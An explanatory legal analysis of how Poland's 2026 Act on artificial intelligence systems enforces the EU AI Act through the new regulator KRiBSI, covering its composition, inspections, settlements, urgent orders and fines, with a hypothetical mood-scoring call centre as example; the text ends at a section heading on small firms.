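# Sanctions and enforcement under Poland's Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems

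## What does the Act add to the EU's AI Act, and who enforces it?

Poland's Act of 3 July 2026 on artificial intelligence systems ("the Act") is the national law that Polish authorities use to enforce the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The AI Act bans some uses of artificial intelligence, sets safety and documentation duties for others, and requires that people be told when they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system under their authority for non-personal purposes. The Act creates the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI, its Polish abbreviation) to enforce those duties. KRiBSI can inspect firms and institutions, order them to correct faults, and impose administrative fines,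 which it decides itself rather than through a criminal court.

### Why a regulation needs a statute

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so its bans and duties bind firms in Poland without any Polish law, but Poland had to pass a law before firms could be fined under it. Article 99 of the AI Act sets maximum fines (€35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches) and lists the criteria for choosing an amount. It leaves member states to provide the authority that imposes the fine, the procedure and the court that hears the appeal.

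The government argued in the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the explanatory memorandum to its bill, that Poland needed new supervisory powers, a complaints route and a procedure for fines, and could not create these by non-legislative means alone. According to the memorandum, the bill has no chapter on what providers and deployers must do because the EU's AI Act already covers that directly.

The enacted text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), follows this division. Under Article 104, KRiBSI imposes fines in the cases, in the amounts and under the conditions set by the AI Act. Under Article 109, appeals go to the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection, part of the Warsaw Regional Court. The Polish Act also adds provisions of its own, including individual opinions, in which KRiBSI tells an applicant how the rules apply to its case and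 is bound by the answer.

The digital affairs ministry published a first draft of the bill in October 2024. The government adopted the bill on 31 March 2026, and it reached the Sejm as print 2443. Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026) reported the Sejm's vote on 11 June. The final text dates from 3 July. President Karol Nawrocki had signed it by 24 July, and the official journal published it on 27 July.

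### What KRiBSI could enforce on 28 October 2026

The Act takes effect in stages under Article 127. The minister's duty to prepare an office for KRiBSI began the day after the Act was published on 27 July 2026. Most of the other provisions, including the articles that create KRiBSI, took effect on 11 August, after 14 days. The enforcement provisions took effect on 28 October, after three months. They cover inspections (chapter 3), administrative proceedings (chapters 4 and 5), fines and offences (chapter 8), and the changes to other laws that allow cases to go to the competition court (chapter 9). The provisions on individual opinions took effect the same day.

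By then, the AI Act's bans had applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties for breaking them since 2 August 2025. For almost fifteen months after that second date, a banned practice in Poland could in principle attract a fine, but no Polish authority had the power to impose one. The transparency duties, which include labelling AI-generated content, began on 2 August 2026, as Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026) noted.

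Before her appointment, KRiBSI's first chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, named early targets that fit this list: systems that assess emotions at work, which the AI Act bans outside medical and safety uses, and the labelling of deepfakes.

High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses such as recruitment, or those that serve as safety components of regulated products. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2027 for the products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would delay these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The proposal also included a grace period on machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market. In its memorandum, the government describes the Omnibus as still under negotiation and expects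 it to change the high-risk rules considerably. Whether a high-risk duty, or the marking duty for an older system, was enforceable on 28 October depends on the Omnibus rather than the Polish Act.

It is also unclear whether KRiBSI can already enforce the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Sejm memorandum, the bill does not cover the high-risk area, and later laws will bring in the authorities responsible for medicine, transport, public security, border protection and other sectors. The enacted wording is broader. Article 6 tasks KRiBSI with checking compliance with the whole EU AI Act, and Article 55 lets it call on experts from the ministry's subordinate units to help inspectors judge a system against the AI Act's high-risk requirements. KRiBSI probably holds a general power now, from which later laws will remove particular sectors, but a firm in one of those sectors could cite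 the memorandum to argue that KRiBSI has no such power over it.

### Seven seats and a quorum of five

KRiBSI is Poland's market surveillance authority for AI, which means it checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the AI Act. Under Article 19, it has seven members: a chair, two deputies and four unpaid members named by the head of the competition and consumer office, the financial supervision authority, the broadcasting council and the head of the electronic communications office.

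The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the consent of the Senate, the upper house, and nobody may serve more than two terms. If the Senate does not vote within a month, this counts as consent. Under the 2024 draft, the prime minister would have picked the chair from candidates selected by a qualification panel, according to comments by the Polish Chamber of Commerce, KIG (2024). Moving the choice to parliament made the regulator somewhat more independent of the government.

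Three opposition-minded members of the Sejm's digital affairs committee proposed requiring a three-fifths majority for the chair's appointment, in a minority motion included in the committee's report, Sejm (2026). The final Act has no such threshold, but the first appointment would have met it. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reported 271 votes for Krzypkowska on 18 September, 24 against and 140 abstentions, which is 62% of those voting. By 30 September the newspaper was interviewing her as chair.

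Decisions need a simple majority with at least five people present (Article 21). With all seven seats full, two people can be absent. With both deputies' posts vacant, only five people remain, and all of them must take part. A single illness would then stop KRiBSI from deciding anything, as would one member's recusal from a case. The absence of any one of the four outside regulators' nominees would be enough to block a fine. Remote sessions and votes by correspondence make it easier to take part, but they do not lower the five-person minimum. Article 43 also forbids KRiBSI to delegate decisions in infringement cases to staff. Only a deputy may preside in the chair's absence, so nobody can stand in for the chair while both deputies' posts are vacant.

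Filling the two posts is slow by design. The chair must advertise them for at least 21 days, then appoint from up to three candidates proposed by a five-person panel. The chair chooses two of the panel's members. The head of the data protection office, the president of the Polish Academy of Sciences and the Social Council for Artificial Intelligence choose one each. KRiBSI itself elects the Social Council, an advisory body of 9 to 15 people, and until the deputies are appointed, this election also requires all five voting members to be present.

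On 2 November 2026, the home page of KRiBSI (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji) carried news of its first session, the launch of its online services and the start of recruitment to the Council, but no news of deputies. Without a Council there could be no complete panel, so KRiBSI almost certainly entered its enforcement period with no deputies and a quorum that required every sitting member to be present.

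A version of the bill under discussion in June 2026 gave the Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, a seat on the panel. Trociuk (2026), writing as deputy Commissioner, objected that the office might later have to examine complaints about a selection in which its representative had taken part. The Commissioner's *Further opinion of the CHR on the draft law* raised a similar objection to a seat on KRiBSI itself. The enacted Act gives the Commissioner neither seat, only the right to propose candidates for the Council.

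### Is KRiBSI independent?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. In its memorandum in the Sejm's papers, the government rules out the digital affairs minister as supervisor because the regulation requires independence from government administration. But KRiBSI has no office of its own. Under Article 43 of the Polish Act, the digital affairs ministry provides its administration, and employees of a unit inside that ministry carry out its inspections.

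Article 126 caps the Act's cost to the state budget at 9.30 million zloty in 2026 and 23.74 million in 2027, rising to 29.68 million in 2035, for a total of about 248 million over the ten years. The minister monitors spending against this cap, and the chair has to cut costs if spending threatens to exceed it. The salaries of the chair and deputies come from the minister's part of the budget. If the chair dies or leaves office early, the minister picks which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor.

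During the first appointment, the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog and 21 others pressed the point in *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), which asked the speakers of both houses to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing. A hearing took place at the Senate on 15 September, where representatives of such groups questioned Krzypkowska about the new regulator's independence, among other things, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). Four days earlier, Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, had identified her as the only candidate so far and as deputy director of the digital affairs ministry's GovTech department. Wirtualnemedia.pl's *To jedyna kandydatka na szefową komisji ds. AI. Pracowała m.in. w Microsofcie* (2026) still listed her as the only candidate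 on 17 September, the day before the vote. The regulator's first head therefore came from the ministry it depends on for staff, where she had also been responsible for PLLuM, the Polish national language model.

The objection is stronger because the data protection authority has no seat on KRiBSI, and the Polish Act provides for cooperation with it mainly in regulatory sandboxes, the supervised settings in which firms test new systems. The AI Act gives data protection authorities a larger role in supervising high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts. It requires the supervisor of these systems to be either the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions under the EU's 2016 directive on police data. Those conditions include choosing its own staff and having a separate public budget, and KRiBSI, as the Polish Act sets it up, would struggle to meet either.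 Poland can put off this problem only as long as it leaves these systems to later legislation.

The government's main argument is that expertise is scarce. According to the memorandum, no existing Polish body has the mix of skills that the AI Act demands, from machine learning to fundamental rights. Spreading the work over several regulators would mean paying for that expertise several times, and the regulators would compete for the same few specialists. The memorandum cites Spain, which also set up a new body, and an April 2024 consultation in which most respondents favoured one. This is a good argument for a single specialised regulator, but it gives no reason to place the regulator's staff in a ministry.

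The case for KRiBSI's independence has to rest on the legal guarantees. Article 19 declares the chair, deputies and members independent in their work for KRiBSI, and Article 43 extends this to ministry staff when they act on its authorisation. The chair has some real protection, because parliament can remove her only on listed grounds, such as a conviction for an intentional offence, a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules or an illness of more than three months. The articles on KRiBSI's organisation set no fixed term for the four outside members. The staff have only the declaration, and the ministry's director general, who handles personnel matters, need only "cooperate" with the chair. Only KRiBSI's members can decide a case, so any influence the ministry has would show earlier, in the number of inspectors and the time they have for an awkward case.

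### Who falls outside the Act

Article 2 excludes national defence, the work of the special services (the civilian and military intelligence and counter-intelligence agencies and the anti-corruption bureau) and scientific research and development. The research exclusion ends when a team tests a system in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are also excluded, unless they are high-risk or fall under the AI Act's bans or transparency duties.

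According to the memorandum, the special services are meant to stay entirely outside KRiBSI's authority. The Act instead lets the prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the services if there is one, inspect how they use AI, so the government supervises its own services without an outside regulator. An amendment to the law on the Internal Security Agency and the Foreign Intelligence Agency also adds a separate section on AI to their activity reports.

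Article 3 exempts private individuals who use AI only for personal purposes. The use must have no connection with business, farming or professional activity, and even small-scale trade that Polish law allows without registering a business counts as such activity. Someone who makes AI pictures for friends is outside the Act, but may be a deployer if they sell a few online each month.

### General-purpose models

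The same article applies the Act's rules on AI systems to general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and many other products, unless the Act provides otherwise. Read alone, this provision would let KRiBSI investigate and fine the developer of a large language model over its duties as a model provider.

KRiBSI cannot enforce the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, because Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to do so. The Commission's AI Office carries out this task, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine model providers. EU law prevails over a Polish statute that conflicts with it, but here the two need not conflict. Article 1 of the Polish Act covers the supervision of such models only to the extent that the AI Act does, and Article 104 ties KRiBSI's fines to the AI Act's own conditions. KRiBSI's remaining role is mostly to cooperate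 with model providers, which Article 6 lists among its tasks, and, if it chooses, to ask the European Commission to use its powers.

KRiBSI has a larger role once a model becomes part of a product. If a Polish company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model, the tool is an AI system and KRiBSI supervises it. If KRiBSI cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. When one company makes both the model and the system, as with a large AI developer's chatbot, Article 75 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the system's compliance. A Polish employer that deploys the chatbot still answers to KRiBSI for its own duties as a deployer.

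## How does KRiBSI inspect a firm and run a case against it?

Suppose a call centre in Łódź uses software that scores its workers' moods from their voices. This practice is banned and is one of KRiBSI's early targets. A case would normally start with an inspection, in which inspectors establish the facts and KRiBSI recommends corrections. If the call centre ignores the recommendations, or if the breach looks serious from the start, KRiBSI can open infringement proceedings, which may end in a fine or a settlement. These steps are in chapters 3 to 5 of the Act, as printed in Dziennik Ustaw.

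### Notice and remote inspection

KRiBSI can inspect a firm under a plan it has approved, in response to information it has received, or as part of its general monitoring of compliance. A worker's complaint about the call centre would count as information. KRiBSI can act on its own initiative, or at the request of one of its members or a public body that protects fundamental rights. The chair lists these public bodies under Article 77 of the AI Act.

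The inspection cannot begin until seven days after the call centre receives notice of it. It must begin within 30 days of the notice under Poland's general Business Law, which fills gaps in the Act's inspection rules when the target is a firm. For bodies that are not businesses, a 2011 law on inspections in government administration fills those gaps.

Inspections are remote by default under Article 49, so the firm sends files and answers questions electronically. The Business Law normally requires the firm's consent for a remote inspection, but the Act excludes that requirement, so the call centre could not insist on a visit.

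KRiBSI can order a visit, or skip the seven days' notice, if it reasonably suspects harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, or if such harm is significantly likely. Most of the AI Act's bans exist to protect fundamental rights, so KRiBSI could probably justify an unannounced visit in many of the cases it cares about most, including this one.

### What inspectors can see

Each inspector needs a personal authorisation, signed by the chair, that states the inspection's subject, start date and expected end date. Inspectors declare in writing that no close relative runs or works for a business that KRiBSI is likely to inspect. In joint investigations, KRiBSI can let staff from another EU country's authority or the European Commission take part.

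Inspectors can demand documents, emails, storage devices and access to IT systems if they relate to the subject of the inspection. They can also demand data in another company's cloud service, to the extent that the inspected firm can access it. They can make copies, secure evidence and, after telling the firm, record the inspection.

They can also require explanations. According to the government's memorandum in the Sejm papers, they can ask how a system works and have the firm prepare analyses or calculations. The call centre might have to work out how its mood scores had affected bonuses, even if it had never done so before.

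The Act gives inspectors no power to search by force. KRiBSI can ask the police for help in specially justified cases, but the officers' job is to keep order and protect the people present. It must request this help seven days before the inspection, or three in urgent cases, so even an unannounced visit takes a few days to arrange if KRiBSI wants police there.

### Source code and lawyers' letters

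KRiBSI's access to source code depends on the type of system. For a high-risk system, Article 74 of the AI Act gives KRiBSI access, as a market surveillance authority, on a reasoned request and under two conditions. KRiBSI must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

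In a case about a banned practice, KRiBSI would have to rely mainly on Article 52 of the Polish Act, which covers "other data" and IT systems and is broad enough to include a code repository. A provider could object that this would leave the code of simpler systems less protected than the code of high-risk ones. KRiBSI would reduce the risk of that objection succeeding if it met the conditions of Article 74 anyway. If the call centre rents the software online, it probably has no code to hand over, and KRiBSI would have to go to the provider.

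Article 54 protects communications with a lawyer that serve the firm's legal defence in the inspection, and documents the firm drew up solely to get legal help with that defence. If the firm declares a document protected, the inspector may look at it only enough to identify its author, addressee, title, subject and date. An inspector who doubts the claim must send the document under seal to the competition court, which has a month to decide who gets it. The firm must prove that the document is protected and can appeal the court's order, which takes effect only once it is final.

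This protection is narrow. If the call centre's lawyers warned it a year earlier, before any inspection was announced, that the software might be illegal, their letter was not part of its defence in the inspection. KRiBSI could therefore argue that it may read the letter, which would be useful evidence that the firm knew of the risk.

### How long can an inspection last?

The Act sets no maximum inspection time, but Article 55 of the Business Law limits how long one authority may spend inspecting a firm in a calendar year. The limit is 6 working days for a micro-firm, 18 for a small firm, 24 for a medium-sized firm and 48 for a large one. There are exceptions, such as a direct threat to life, health or the environment, but harm to fundamental rights as such is not one of them. KRiBSI could therefore urgently inspect a micro-firm over a suspected rights violation and still have only six working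 days there.

The six-day cap leaves little time to examine a machine-learning system. It is also unclear how to count the days of a remote inspection, since the cap covers inspections "at" the firm. If KRiBSI runs out of time, it can continue gathering evidence in infringement proceedings, which the cap does not cover.

Firms have two other protections under the Business Law. A firm can object within three working days if the authority breaks certain inspection rules, including those on notice and length. The objection normally pauses the inspection until the authority rules on it. The Act extends this right of objection to individuals who do not run a business. The Business Law also bars authorities from using evidence gathered in breach of the inspection rules if the breach substantially affected the result.

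### The report and the recommendations

After the inspection, the inspector sends the firm an electronic report with the findings and the evidence. The firm has 14 days to sign it or object in writing, twice as long as in the government's bill. If the inspector agrees with an objection, an annex corrects the report; otherwise the inspector must explain why not. A firm that does neither is treated as refusing to sign, but the case continues.

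If the report identifies faults, KRiBSI issues recommendations that call on the firm to correct them and may specify how. The firm normally gets at least 30 days to do this and report back. KRiBSI can set a shorter deadline only if the firm agrees or has committed the same breaches before. If the firm misses the deadline or fails to report, KRiBSI may open infringement proceedings.

It is less clear whether KRiBSI has to wait before opening proceedings. Under the memorandum, KRiBSI would issue recommendations only for minor breaches and would have to open proceedings over serious ones. The enacted text does not make this distinction. Article 57 provides for recommendations whenever an inspection finds faults, while Article 58 lets KRiBSI open proceedings as soon as an inspection suggests a breach. KRiBSI can probably do both at once, so the call centre should not count on a 30-day grace period.

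### Infringement proceedings and warnings

KRiBSI can open infringement proceedings on its own initiative, including after an inspection or a complaint. One of its members, a fundamental-rights body or the Social Council can also request them. Only those against whom KRiBSI opened the case are parties to it, so the person who complained is not.

Proceedings may last no more than six months from the day the party receives the order opening them. The Act sets no penalty for missing this deadline. Polish administrative law usually treats such limits as instructions to the authority, so a late decision would not automatically be void, though the party would probably raise the delay in court.

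During the proceedings, KRiBSI can issue a warning if it reasonably suspects a breach. The warning lists the steps that would restore compliance. KRiBSI might tell the call centre to block access to the mood scores, change how the software works, or inform the workers it had scored. The party has 21 days to report what it has done.

A party that ignores a warning faces three possible consequences:

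- KRiBSI can order it to inform users, business partners, workers or other affected people.
- KRiBSI can alert Polish fundamental-rights bodies, the European Commission and authorities in other EU countries.
- KRiBSI can announce on its public information page that the party did not comply.

KRiBSI needs a decision, not just a warning, to force the call centre to switch the software off. A warning puts pressure on a company mainly through publicity, which may do far more harm to one that sells to the public than to one few people have heard of. KRiBSI can publish the announcement when it only suspects a breach, so the right to challenge the warning in the competition court is important. A party that complies with the warning may later have its fine reduced.

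If KRiBSI finds a breach and the parties have not settled, it issues a decision ordering the party to remedy the effects within 14 days. KRiBSI sets the fine in a further decision, in which it must take timely compliance into account. Fourteen days would be enough for the call centre to switch off the scoring and perhaps to correct the bonuses, but very little time for a provider that has to retrain a model. Oddly, a formal decision allows half as much time as a recommendation.

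### Are seven days enough to judge a dangerous system?

Article 63 provides a faster procedure for systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights within the meaning of Article 79 of the AI Act. KRiBSI must open proceedings if it has sufficient reasons to find that a system presents such a risk, and the proceedings may last no more than seven days.

If KRiBSI finds a direct risk to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the operator to stop using the system or withdraw it from the market or from use. It can make the order enforceable immediately. "Operator" includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so KRiBSI could address the order to the call centre or its supplier. KRiBSI must then inform the European Commission and, where relevant, the body that certified the system and authorities in other EU countries.

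KRiBSI's deadline of seven calendar days is hard to reconcile with the AI Act. Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate whether the system complies with all the AI Act's requirements, and to cooperate with fundamental-rights bodies if their field is affected. If the system does not comply, the authority gives the operator up to 15 working days to correct it. Article 79 also applies a rule from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation that gives the operator at least 10 working days to comment before the authority takes a measure, unless urgency makes this impossible. KRiBSI can therefore meet its own deadline only by invoking urgency, which it would have to justify each time.

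The Polish wording makes this harder. The seven-day limit covers every case opened because of an Article 79 risk, but KRiBSI can issue the order only if the risk is direct. Under the AI Act, sufficient reason to suspect a risk triggers the evaluation, whereas in Poland a very similar test starts the seven-day period.

KRiBSI can make the seven-day limit workable by doing most of the work before it opens an urgent case. It can gather evidence in an inspection, open the case when the file is nearly complete, and use the seven days to hear the operator and vote. If the danger proves less direct, it can continue in ordinary proceedings. Seven days should be enough for a system whose harm is already well documented, but not for evaluating a complex model from scratch. KRiBSI would also have to reach its quorum within that time.

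### Settling for a lower fine

Chapter 5 lets KRiBSI end a case by settlement. KRiBSI can offer one if it thinks this would serve the aims of the AI Act, or the party can ask for one. The party must have ended the breach or restored compliance, and it must disclose all the important facts with evidence, including who else took part. The party may also promise to repair the effects or compensate the people it harmed.

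A settlement normally lowers the fine by 20% to 70%. The reduction is 30% to 90% if KRiBSI opened the case because the firm reported itself, and the firm had already stopped the breach and made a full disclosure. A fine of PLN 1,000,000 would fall to between PLN 300,000 and PLN 800,000 in an ordinary settlement, or to between PLN 100,000 and PLN 700,000 after self-reporting. In exceptional circumstances, such as when the firm has repaired the effects of the breach, KRiBSI can waive the sanction.

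Because the discount ranges overlap, a firm that reports itself might still get a smaller discount than one KRiBSI catches. KRiBSI has to consider how the breach ended, how useful the disclosure was and what the party promised, but no formula converts these into a percentage. KRiBSI also estimates the fine it would have imposed without a settlement, so a party has no independent figure to check its discount against.

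The procedure has several steps:

1. KRiBSI issues an order allowing a settlement and sets a deadline of up to a month, which it can extend by up to three months.
2. The party has 14 days to declare that it wants to settle. It then discloses the facts, with criminal liability for false statements.
3. KRiBSI drafts the settlement and gives the party at least 14 days to accept it.
4. The party accepts the whole text, using a formula set out in the Act. Any change to the formula makes the acceptance ineffective, and silence counts as rejection.
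5. KRiBSI issues a final decision on the agreed terms, and the party gives up its right to appeal.

The six-month limit on proceedings does not run during the talks, so a case with long negotiations could last more than ten months. If the party later breaks a substantial part of its promises, KRiBSI must reopen the case and deduct what the party has already paid from any new fine. KRiBSI can reopen the case for up to ten years.

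If the talks fail, KRiBSI and other authorities cannot use the party's statements against it, provided the statements contained something KRiBSI did not already know. This protection covers only evidence "in the nature of a statement", which may leave out emails and system logs that existed before the talks. It also applies only to proceedings against the party itself, so managers and suppliers whom the call centre names cannot rely on it. That could make a firm's own managers reluctant to settle.

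KRiBSI cannot settle if the party's conduct led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list comes from the AI Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), but the Polish Act leaves out one item in that definition, breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights. The call centre could therefore settle, and in theory pay nothing, even if it had unlawfully scored hundreds of workers for years.

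The government argues in its memorandum that settlements will let KRiBSI learn the full facts faster and get harm repaired sooner than in ordinary proceedings, and that a firm cannot use one to escape responsibility because it must first end the breach and disclose everything. This is a reasonable case for discounts, especially for a regulator with few staff, but a weaker one for full waivers over rights violations. Few of the banned practices injure anyone physically, so the bar on settlements will seldom apply to the AI Act's most serious category of breach.

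### What if a firm refuses to cooperate?

Anyone who obstructs an inspection or infringement proceedings commits a petty offence under Article 112. The penalty is a fine or restriction of liberty, which usually means community service. People who act on behalf of a company face the same penalty. Poland's general rules on petty offences cap the fine at PLN 5,000 and set restriction of liberty at one month.

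Article 112 does not apply to a firm that gives KRiBSI incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, because the AI Act already provides an administrative fine for that, of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. A firm that hands over a doctored file therefore risks a fine of millions of euros, while a manager who refuses to hand over anything may risk PLN 5,000. This creates an incentive to refuse a request rather than give a misleading answer. KRiBSI could argue that failing to reply counts as giving incomplete information, but a court might not accept such a broad reading of a penalty. The difference is smaller for high-risk systems, because the AI Act separately requires cooperation with the authorities and allows large fines for failing to cooperate.

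Article 113 sets the same petty-offence penalty for ignoring an urgent order to stop using or withdraw a system. A PLN 5,000 fine will not deter a company that profits from the system. KRiBSI would have to rely on other tools, such as an AI Act fine for the underlying breach or coercive fines under Poland's general law on administrative enforcement, which can total up to PLN 200,000 for a company.

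### The first inspections

At her Senate hearing in September 2026, Krzypkowska said that the first inspection plan would cover emotion assessment at work, apps that "undress" people in photos, and tools that generate sexual images of children. Rzeczpospolita quoted her as saying that bans on the image tools would start on 2 December 2026 and that protecting women and children online was crucial to her. She mostly presented KRiBSI as a regulator set up to give firms legal certainty and help them use AI safely, rather than to punish them.

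The image tools will probably be harder to inspect than the call centre, because an employer has an address, staff and records in Poland, while the maker of an undressing app may be anonymous or abroad. KRiBSI's inspectors cannot simply visit a maker abroad, and a Polish petty-offence fine has little effect there.

Complaints were arriving by 30 September, four weeks before KRiBSI's enforcement powers took effect, according to the headline of Rzeczpospolita's interview with Krzypkowska, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026). On 2 November KRiBSI's home page showed no news of an inspection or a case. KRiBSI need not announce inspections, but an ordinary one could not have begun by then, because even if KRiBSI had sent a notice on 28 October, the seven-day notice period would have run until 4 November. A firm that used its full 14 days to respond to the report and 30 days to carry out the recommendations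 could not have faced proceedings for ignoring them before about 20 December.

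## How large can a fine be, and are small firms and public bodies treated differently?

The Polish Act has no scale of fines. Article 104 leaves the amounts to Chapter XII of the EU AI Act, which gives only maximums. The first draft already took its amounts from the AI Act, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's summary, *Projekt ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024). Because neither law gives a starting point for a typical breach, KRiBSI's first fines will be hard to predict.

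### Three ceilings

For each type of breach, Article 99 of the AI Act sets a fixed amount and a percentage of the firm's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The maximum fine is the higher of the two for a larger firm and the lower for a small or medium-sized firm.

| Breach | Ceiling | Large firm, €1 billion turnover | Small firm, €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €70 million | €700,000 |
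| Listed duties for high-risk systems, and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €30 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority or certification body | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million | €100,000 |

The 3% tier covers the main duties of those who make, import, distribute or deploy high-risk systems, and of the bodies that certify them. It also covers the transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes.

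The maximum fine for a company that publishes an unlabelled deepfake is therefore €30 million for the large firm in the table and €300,000 for the small one. KRiBSI converts the euro amounts at the National Bank of Poland's average rate for 28 January. At PLN 4.20 to the euro, roughly the rate in late January 2026, these maximums are about PLN 126 million and PLN 1.26 million.

Two business groups, IAB Polska and Konfederacja Lewiatan, wanted the bill to use the exchange rate from the last day of the previous year, as competition law does. The digital affairs ministry (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) replied that the bill's rule matches the one in Poland's data protection act. Its reply appears in *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, a table of responses to comments on the bill.

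In the top two tiers, the percentage exceeds the fixed amount only when turnover is above €500 million. A larger firm with a turnover of €100 million can therefore be fined up to €15 million for an unlabelled deepfake, which is 15% of its turnover. If the firm is a Polish subsidiary, KRiBSI may count the whole group's turnover. The EU Court of Justice does this for maximum fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which uses the same word, "undertaking".

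### Breaches without a fine

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires firms to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, and requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights. Article 99 does not list either duty, so it sets no fine amount for breaching them.

The enacted wording allows fines only "in the cases" set by Chapter XII, although the government's memorandum in the Sejm papers describes the fining power as covering every breach of the AI Act. A court would probably follow the enacted wording, since an authority should not impose a penalty that no provision sets. KRiBSI could still find a breach and order the firm to correct it.

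The same problem affects breaches of the Polish Act itself. Article 1 mentions fines for these, but Article 104 provides none. KRiBSI may impose a higher fine for the original breach if a firm ignores an order to remedy it, but cannot impose a separate fine for disobeying the order.

### How KRiBSI sets the amount

KRiBSI must consider the criteria in Article 99(7) of the AI Act and refer to them in its written reasons. They cover:

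- how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered;
- whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently, what safeguards it had, and what it gained or saved;
- whether it reported the breach, cooperated with the authorities and reduced the harm;
- its size, turnover and market share;
- any fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same breach or the same conduct.

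For the call centre that scores its workers' moods, KRiBSI would look at how many workers the software scored, for how long, and whether the scores affected their pay. If the data protection authority had already fined the company for the same recordings, KRiBSI would have to take that into account too.

Lewiatan argued that the law should say KRiBSI "may" impose a fine, because Article 99(7) applies to the decision whether to fine as well as to the amount. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji refused, saying that KRiBSI should impose a fine whenever the conditions are met and that settlements allow for leniency. The Act keeps the mandatory wording.

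Article 110 also prevents KRiBSI from applying a general rule in the Code of Administrative Procedure. Under that rule, an authority drops a fine and gives only a caution if the breach was negligible and has stopped, or if an earlier penalty for the same conduct was enough.

Lewiatan's reading of the AI Act is the better one, and the AI Act prevails if the two laws conflict. The dispute has less effect on the size of the fine, because Article 99 sets no minimum and KRiBSI could impose a token amount. But KRiBSI must publish a list of systems that have led to a fine, naming the operator, and being listed could harm a small supplier more than the fine itself.

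### What if a firm withholds its accounts?

Under Article 105, a firm has 14 days to supply the data KRiBSI needs to calculate the fine. Business groups asked for 30 or 60 days, but the ministry considered the task too simple to need that long. If the data are missing or unusable, KRiBSI estimates the figure from the firm's size, type of business and public financial information.

Withholding data is especially risky for a small firm, because KRiBSI might treat it as a larger firm if it doesn't provide the staff numbers and accounts that show it qualifies for the lower ceiling.

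### Paying the fine

The firm must pay within 30 days of the decision becoming final, and an appeal postpones payment. KRiBSI can defer payment or allow instalments if the firm shows an important interest. It then charges interest at the reduced rate for late taxes. It can cancel the arrangement if the firm misses an instalment or if relevant new facts emerge. A firm can challenge a refusal in the competition court.

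Under Article 107, KRiBSI can reduce a fine by 10% to 50% if the firm carries out the steps in an earlier warning within three months of receiving the fine. KRiBSI cannot reduce the fine if the breach caused death or serious harm to health, or if it never issued a warning.

If a firm does not appeal, its fine becomes final after a month and is due 30 days later, so the firm may have to pay in full while it still has a month to earn the reduction. The rule also gives a firm that ignored a warning another chance to benefit from obeying it. A firm that complied before the fine may not qualify for the reduction, so KRiBSI should give that firm at least as much credit when it sets the fine.

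Article 111 applies the tax-debt provisions of Poland's tax code to unpaid fines. Lewiatan objected that the code is meant for taxes, but the ministry kept the rule because such rules were already familiar in Polish law. Under those provisions, board members can be liable for a company's tax arrears if the authorities cannot collect from the company. KRiBSI could probably also hold them liable for a fine the company cannot pay, unless they have a defence, such as having filed for bankruptcy in time.

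Under Article 106, fines go to the state budget. An earlier draft would have let KRiBSI's office fund itself from fines, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs dropped this provision after IAB Polska and Lewiatan warned of a conflict of interest.

### Can KRiBSI fine earlier conduct?

KRiBSI gained its power to fine on 28 October 2026, almost fifteen months after the EU AI Act's penalty rules began to apply. The Polish Act, as printed in Dziennik Ustaw, has no transitional rule for earlier conduct.

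If the call centre stopped scoring moods in June 2025, KRiBSI almost certainly cannot fine it, because not even the EU's penalty rules applied then. If it was still scoring moods in November 2026, KRiBSI can fine it at least for the period from 28 October.

The difficult case is a call centre that stopped the banned practice in September 2026. KRiBSI could argue that the ban and the maximum fine already existed in EU law, and that Poland only added an authority and a procedure. The company could answer that Article 99 requires member states to lay down the penalties, and Poland had not yet done so. It could also rely on the Code of Administrative Procedure, which applies the earlier law if it is more favourable to the party, because the earlier Polish law provided for no fine.

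The company has the better argument, because it could not have found any Polish provision that let an authority fine it. It would be safer for KRiBSI to base its first fines on conduct that continued after 28 October and not to increase them for the earlier months. For later breaches, the Code normally allows an authority to impose a fine within five years of the breach or its effects.

### The lower ceiling for small firms

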